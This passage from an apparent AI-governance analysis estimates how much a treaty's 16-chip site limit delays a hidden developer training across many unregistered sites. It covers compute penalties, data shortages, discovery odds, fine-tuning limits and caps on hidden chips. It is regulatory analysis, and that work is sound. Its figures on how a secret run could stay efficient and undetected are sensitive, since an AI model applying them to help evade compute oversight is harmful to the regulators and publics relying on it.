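The 6.6-month figure is therefore inconsistent, because the penalty of 4.3 comes from a 740-day run, which makes sense only under the treaty's slow growth. A developer under current conditions would train for 4.5 months and need more than five times as many sites to perform the same operations. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the additional copies would raise M to about 6 and the delay to about 8 months. Rahman notes that even six-month runs would far exceed the legal compute thresholds, so shorter runs make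 evasion less efficient but still feasible.

A falling penalty also shortens the longest useful run, because an evader who starts later can use better low-communication methods. If the penalty falls by a factor of 1.5 each year under the treaty (h = 1.5), the longest useful run (T) drops from 740 days to 406, and the delay caused by a penalty of 4.3 drops from 35 months to 19.

The limit is less strict if an evader can add hardware during a run. The formula assumes that chips, methods and budget stay fixed from the start, but participants joined and left Covenant-72B throughout its training. In one test, Douillard and colleagues temporarily quadrupled the number of groups and finished in 62% of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality. An evader who adds newer chips mid-run has less reason to stop after 740 days.

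## What a compute-equivalent figure leaves out

M compares the compute that two developers need to train models with the same error on text. It leaves out the cost of running the model, the gains from later training, shortages of text and the chance that inspectors find the operation. M is also a poor measure of the effect of rules that limit how many chips an evader can hide.

### A small model that is cheap to run

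The quality adjustment, χ, treats a small model trained on a lot of text as a waste of compute, although such a model needs less compute to run. Rahman notes that developers usually use about as much compute running a model over its lifetime as training it, within a factor of ten, and calls the adjustment "excessively pessimistic" for modest imbalances.

For the 34-site run, M is between 2.7 and 4.3, depending on what the unhindered developer would have trained instead. According to the re-fitted Chinchilla law, a developer with a single cluster could match the error of the evader's model in several ways:

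| Unhindered developer's aim | Parameters | Training compute | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least training compute | 245 billion | 6.2×10^24 FLOP | 4.3 |
| Same running cost as the evader's model | 160 billion | 6.7×10^24 FLOP | 4.0 |
| Same amount of text per parameter as the evader | 97 billion | 1.0×10^25 FLOP | 2.7 |

A developer can match the evader's compute per token of use with only 8% more training compute than the minimum, so M barely changes. M falls to 2.7 only if the developer would go further and train a model with 97 billion parameters. That model needs more training compute than the 160-billion-parameter model but less to run, and the savings make up the difference after about 26 trillion tokens of use. A company with millions of customers might reach that figure, but a group that wants a dangerous model for its own use probably would not.

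One correction is to include the compute each developer uses to run its model. If each model processes 25 trillion tokens, the evader needs about 3.5×10^25 operations in total, while an unhindered developer could manage with 1.4×10^25 by training a model with about 125 billion parameters. The ratio is then 2.5, because the 16-chip limit makes training less efficient but hardly affects running the model. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. But this lifetime ratio doesn't belong in the delay formula, since the evader has to finish training before anyone can use the model.

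### Training after the first stage

Rahman simulates only pre-training, because it needs the most communication and is therefore the hardest stage to spread over many sites. The resulting penalty may not apply to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, many chips generate answers and a central trainer uses them to update the model, then has to send the new parameters back to those chips. For a model with 160 billion parameters, a full copy at two bytes per parameter would take about 7 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *SparseRL-Sync* that often more than 99% of the parameters stay the same from one update to the next. Sending only the changes reduces the data about 100-fold, which would cut the 7 hours to about 4 minutes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed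 RL* (2026) reports a similar reduction in a live test over the public internet, with no harm to training.

Lawful developers also spread reinforcement learning over several places. *AuroraRL* (2026) cites the coding company Cursor, whose production training spans three regions with AI chips and four with ordinary processors. The penalty for spreading out reinforcement learning is therefore probably lower than for pre-training, although existing systems lose much of their speed on scattered chips unless developers redesign those systems, according to the same paper. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of M for reinforcement learning.

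An analyst with separate penalties for the two stages could combine them as

M = p × M_pre + (1 − p) × M_later

where p is the share of an unhindered developer's training compute that goes into pre-training. Suppose M_pre is 4.3 and M_later is 1.1, an assumed value. If later training adds 20% to the compute for pre-training, M is 3.8 and the delay is 14 months at 3× a year. If the two stages use equal amounts, M is 2.7 and the delay is 11 months.

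The effect is larger if later training can replace some pre-training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10× more compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on a graduate-level science test. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1× to 100×.

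If a target capability would take 10^25 FLOP with pre-training alone, a tenfold gain from reasoning training reduces the pre-training run to 10^24 FLOP. In Rahman's simulation, the smaller run needs 2 sites instead of 34 and has a penalty of 1.3 instead of 4.3, not counting the compute for reasoning training. Unhindered developers get the same tenfold gain, but it helps an evader more because the penalty from the 16-chip limit is lower for smaller runs.

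The full factor of ten is too high for many purposes. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to letting the model reason for longer when it is used, which increased output 10- to 20-fold for one of Anthropic's Claude models. Training alone would then account for a factor of about 3, which corresponds to Rahman's run at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, with 7 sites and a penalty of 1.7. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed almost no gain from reasoning.

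Later models also differ in capability despite similar pre-training losses. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports nearly identical losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. An M based on pre-training loss would treat the models within each group as equally good.

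Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, takes the opposing view that later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. If so, an evader with a weak pre-trained model can't make up the difference indefinitely, and the penalty on pre-training remains the most important. The figures above don't refute this, since all the models involved had already been through a large pre-training run. But loss is an imperfect measure even of pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call it gameable, because a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have a high loss on ordinary text.

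The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly accounts for later training by banning fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its general limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would reach the fine-tuning limit in about ten weeks. An evader who already has a suitable model could therefore exceed it at a single unregistered site, without the efficiency penalty of distributed training.

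### Running out of text

Neither η nor χ accounts for a shortage of fresh text. The 34-site run needs 28 trillion tokens, whereas an unhindered developer could reach the same error with a 245-billion-parameter model and about 4 trillion tokens. The rule causes this shortage by pushing the evader towards a smaller model trained on more text, so any resulting penalty should be counted in M.

An analyst can account for repeated text by replacing D, the token count in the Chinchilla law, with an effective count that gives repeated tokens less weight. The table assumes the evader has 14.8 trillion fresh tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and repeats some of them to reach 28 trillion.

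| Value of repeated text compared with fresh text | Effective tokens | M | Delay at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 28 trillion | 4.3 | 16 months |
| Half | 21.5 trillion | 5.1 | 18 months |
| None | 14.8 trillion | 6.6 | 21 months |

The last row is an upper limit unless repetition makes the model worse. For the simulated run at 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 235 trillion tokens, the same worst case multiplies M by about 4 and adds 15 months.

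Synthetic text might fill the gap. Generating the missing 13 trillion tokens with an existing model of the same size would take about 16% as many operations as the training run. If the synthetic text were as useful as fresh text, this would raise M to 5.0. But Epoch AI warns that synthetic text would probably change how performance improves with compute, so neither the Chinchilla law nor M would be reliable for such a run.

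### The chance of discovery

Two rules with the same M can expose an evader to very different risks. The memory limit is the clearest example, since it forces an evader to use about five times as many sites but raises hardware costs by only about half in Rahman's estimate.

Duration matters separately from the number of sites because some risks apply to the whole operation. An auditor could notice the payments, or a manager could report the project, however many sites there are. Suppose an operation has a 1% chance per month of being discovered through its central staff or finances, and each site adds a 0.05% chance per month. Without a rule, the evader would use 10 sites for 6 months. The table shows what happens under rules that all have an M of 5 but affect the operation in different ways.

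| How the evader makes up the penalty | Sites | Months | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as many sites | 50 | 6 | 19% |
| Five times as long | 10 | 30 | 36% |
| Five times as many chips at each site | 10 | 6 | 9% |

The probabilities are invented, and a site with five times as many chips might be easier to find. A size limit would also forbid the larger sites. But the example shows why a regulator can't infer the chance of discovery from M. If the risk at each site were ten times as high, adding sites would carry as much risk of discovery as training for longer, and both would carry far more than adding chips at existing sites.

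The risks also depend on what the authorities do. Rahman recommends rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US programme for financial crime that pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia each conducted 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. Evidence from one inspected site may expose the whole network. However, some training methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

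One possible correction is to divide M by the chance of finishing undetected. This gives the expected compute per completed run if the evader loses all its hardware at the end of each failed attempt and then starts again. In the example, an M of 5 becomes 6.2 with more sites, 7.9 with a longer run and 5.5 with more chips per site. The correction is too small if discovery leads to prison or military action, or if the evader can't try again. Reporting the chance of discovery separately is better than including it in a single multiplier.

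In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study developers who split a training run among cloud accounts to stay below a reporting threshold. They judge a rule by how long it makes the run take. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they call a rule "effectively safe" if it forces the run to take three years or more. A typical 100-day run on a fixed number of chips would take that long if M were about 11. But an evader who could get eleven times as many chips would still finish in 100 days, so M alone isn't enough to tell whether a rule meets this standard.

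### Limits on how much compute an evader can hide

The 16-chip limit resembles a tax because an evader can keep training, but less efficiently. A chip registry works more like a cap, because if authorities find and monitor most chips, the evader has only the rest to train on, however efficiently it can use them.

An analyst can turn a cap into a ratio comparable to M:

R = M × C / H

C is the compute an unhindered developer would need for the desired model, and H is the compute the evader can get from its hidden chips before its deadline. M is 1 unless the rule also makes those chips less efficient. When R is above 1, it replaces M in the delay formula, provided H stays constant.

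If 1,000 H100s remain hidden and run at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 2.5×10^25 operations in the 740 days that Rahman allows. The table compares this cap with a penalty that always quadruples the compute required.

| Compute an unhindered developer needs | Delay from a constant 4× tax | R under the cap | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 months | 0.04 | none |
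| 10^25 FLOP | 15 months | 0.4 | none |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 months | 4 | 15 months |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 15 months | 20 | 33 months |

The cap has no effect on small runs, but for larger ones the delay it causes grows with the size of the run. A real tax may also grow with run size, as the one imposed by the 16-chip limit does in Rahman's simulation. If both rules apply to the same hidden chips, their effects multiply. For the 10^26 run, the 4× tax and the cap together give an R of 16 and a delay of 30 months.

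H is difficult to estimate because it depends on chips that the authorities have not found. MIRI expects that locating and tracking existing chips at the start of a treaty would leave little hidden hardware. Barnett is less confident and says large numbers of chips could escape through smuggling or stockpiling before a treaty. Barnett also notes that the absolute number of hidden chips matters, not their share of the total. If the authorities found 99% of ten million chips, 100,000 would remain hidden, a hundred times the number in the example.

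Counting only the final training run also understates how much compute an evader needs. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small share of R&D compute spending at three AI companies. Assuming the final run is a tenth of the total, a project whose final run takes 10^25 operations would need 10^26 in all. R would then be 4 instead of 0.4, and the cap would cause a 15-month delay where the table shows none. An evader who can copy published methods would need fewer experiments.

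Better methods reduce C and therefore weaken the cap. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) writes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that unmonitored chips could soon be enough for dangerous models. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers most models, not all, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more. For an evader satisfied with a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, R would be at most 4 under this cap, compared with 20 for a run the size of Grok 4's.

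### What to report beside M

Two of Rahman's simulated runs show how much a single multiplier can leave out. Both have a target of 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, and their penalties are almost the same. The number of chip-hours is calculated as if each run lasts the full 740 days.

| | 100 Mbps per site | 300 Mbps per site |
|---|---|---|
| M | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Chip-hours | 9.7 million | 6.5 million |
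| Hardware cost | $30.7 million | $18.6 million |
| Sites | 34 | 23 |
| Duration | 740 days | 740 days |
| Model size | 160 billion parameters | 91 billion parameters |
| Training text | 28 trillion tokens | 34 trillion tokens |
| Quality-adjusted compute | 6.4×10^24 FLOP | 4.5×10^24 FLOP |

The second run costs 39% less and uses a third fewer sites. Its model is also cheaper to run, but it needs more training text and is worse, with 30% less quality-adjusted compute. Almost none of these differences show up in the delay formula, which gives 16 months for the first run and 15 for the second.

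An analyst can use chip-hours to connect M to a cap by comparing them with the hidden stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or roughly 86 million to 400 million chip-hours. The 544 chips in the 34-site run would take at least 18 years to supply that many. Money matters because financial investigators look for large purchases. Rahman expects them to fairly easily detect private spending on the scale of the $441 million needed for a model like Llama 3.1-405B, but the $1.6 million for the smallest run would be much less conspicuous.
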